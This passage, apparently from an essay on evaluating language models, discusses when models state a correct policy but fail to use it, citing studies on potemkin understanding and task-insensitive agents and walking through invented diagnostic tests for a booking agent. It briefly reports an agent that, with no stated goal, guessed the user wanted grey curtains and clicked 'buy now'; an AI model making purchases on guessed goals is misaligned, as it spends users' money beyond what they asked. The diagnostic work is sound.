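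The models also contradicted themselves when asked, in a separate conversation, to judge examples they had written. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini less than 2%. A model with one mistaken idea of a concept should be consistent, so these contradictions suggest that some models didn't use a single idea of the concept for both writing and judging the examples.

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 said 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Yet when asked to explain how to compare decimals, it described the method correctly and compared the same two numbers correctly. Zhang attributes this to training on text prediction, arguing that it teaches a model to continue explanations and to continue calculations but gives it no mechanism for using one to guide the other. In LLaMA2-7B, explanations of how to do a sum produced internal representations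 that were clearly separate from those for completed sums.

This separation is weak evidence, because explanations also look very different from equations, and a model could represent the two texts differently while using the same knowledge for both. The decimal mistake may instead have come from treating 9.11 as a software version, where it comes after 9.9, or as the famous date 9/11. Zhang's analysis also excludes models that use tools or extended reasoning. With written reasoning, GPT-5 could keep a running total through more than 2,000 additions, so whatever separates explaining from calculating doesn't stop newer models from calculating reliably.

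The potemkin results are harder to dismiss, but they don't show that models are unlike people in this respect. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human competence. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understand the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than human scores, and many people who can define a sonnet would struggle to write one.

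The objection is right that asking for a definition can't establish that a model has a policy. A definition of ABAB rhyme is not a method for finding words that rhyme, and an explanation of forks and pins is not a method for choosing a chess move.

The best reply uses psychology's distinction between competence and performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives two examples. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but that might be because of their vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, who learned some words but not the grammar. Removing the obstacle revealed that the babies knew something about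 gravity, and made it more likely that Nim lacked the competence to learn a language.

Firestone acknowledges that the theoretical status of the distinction is still disputed, but thinks it is clearly useful in such cases. The same can be said of use failures in language models. Saying that a model has a policy but doesn't use it is useful if it correctly predicts which remedy will work. GPT-5 almost never took a law's number from the table in its instructions when it had a search tool, but always did without the tool, so teaching it to read the table would have been wasted effort. If reminders had failed and only practice had helped, it would have been better to say that GPT-5 hadn't yet learned the skill.

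This reply helps a developer choose a remedy, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model. A reminder may work because the model already had a policy but wasn't using it, or because the reminder led it to write out an explanation it could then follow.

### Right actions without the policy

The opposite mistake is to credit a model with a policy because it acts correctly. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took 400 situations from partway through agents' attempts at household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left the earlier actions, current observation and available actions unchanged. The prompt let the model ask the user a question instead of acting.

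GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses on chores, 36.7% on science experiments and 94.6% on shopping. It was most likely to act when recent events suggested a next step. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe has an obvious reason to open it. In household situations like this, GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or destination.

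Some models noticed the problem but acted anyway. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated the user's goal, then reasoned that the user must want grey curtains because it had just selected grey itself, and clicked "buy now".

These figures count every action, including harmless ones that would suit many goals. The earlier actions also gave some clues about the task. A model that relies on such clues when it has nothing else may still use its instructions when it has them.

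Liu and colleagues therefore also replaced the task with one that made the originally recorded action wrong. Fine-tuning on successful runs generally made models more likely to repeat that action. In one case, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was holding a phone at a drawer. It correctly wrote that its task was to put two phones in the safe, but it put the phone in the drawer. Under the original task, this action would have been correct, and an observer might have concluded that the model was following its instructions.

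The researchers suggest that the model can learn to predict the next action from the situation alone, because the situation usually makes that action obvious in the training examples. They added a penalty to keep the model's predictions dependent on the task, which raised Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%.

An evaluator can guard against this error by pairing each test with a version that has the same situation but a different correct action. A model that passes both is much more likely to be using the task description.

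### An order of tests for one failed run

Suppose that an AI booking agent buys a customer a nonrefundable ticket, although the customer had said that the trip might be cancelled. The harness saved the agent's state just before the purchase. The evaluator can start each of the following tests from a fresh copy of that state, so that no test affects the next. (The results are invented.)

1. Repeat the decision without changes. The agent buys the ticket without checking the refund rules in 14 of 20 runs, so the original mistake was typical.
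2. Check what information the agent had. The customer's warning was in the prompt, and the refund rules were one click away. A better choice was possible.
3. Ask one copy how it would choose a ticket for this customer, without mentioning refunds. It answers that it would compare prices and check the refund rules because the customer might cancel. It can state a good policy and has understood the situation.
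4. Tell other copies to write down their policy for choosing a ticket and follow it, again without mentioning refunds. Now only 3 of 20 buy without checking. With an unrelated instruction of similar length, 13 of 20 do. The main problem looks like a use failure.
5. Change the task. The customer is now certain to travel and wants the cheapest ticket. The agent should buy the nonrefundable one, and it does. It has not simply started avoiding all nonrefundable tickets.

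If the fourth test had made little difference, the evaluator would supply the correct policy, then provide a program that reads the refund rules and applies the policy, and then try both together. Before any training, the evaluator should sample many more attempts to see whether the agent ever checks the rules and acts on them. Light training would come last, because it takes the most resources and changes the model itself.

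The three remaining failures may have other causes, so the evaluator should read those runs. An agent that opened the refund rules and misread them made an execution error, and another reminder probably wouldn't help it.

The obvious remedy for the rest is to require a check, or give the agent a reminder, before every purchase. The evaluator should test the remedy on new bookings with other customers and airlines. If the agent still buys unsuitable tickets about as often as before, the diagnosis was wrong or applied only to this one booking.
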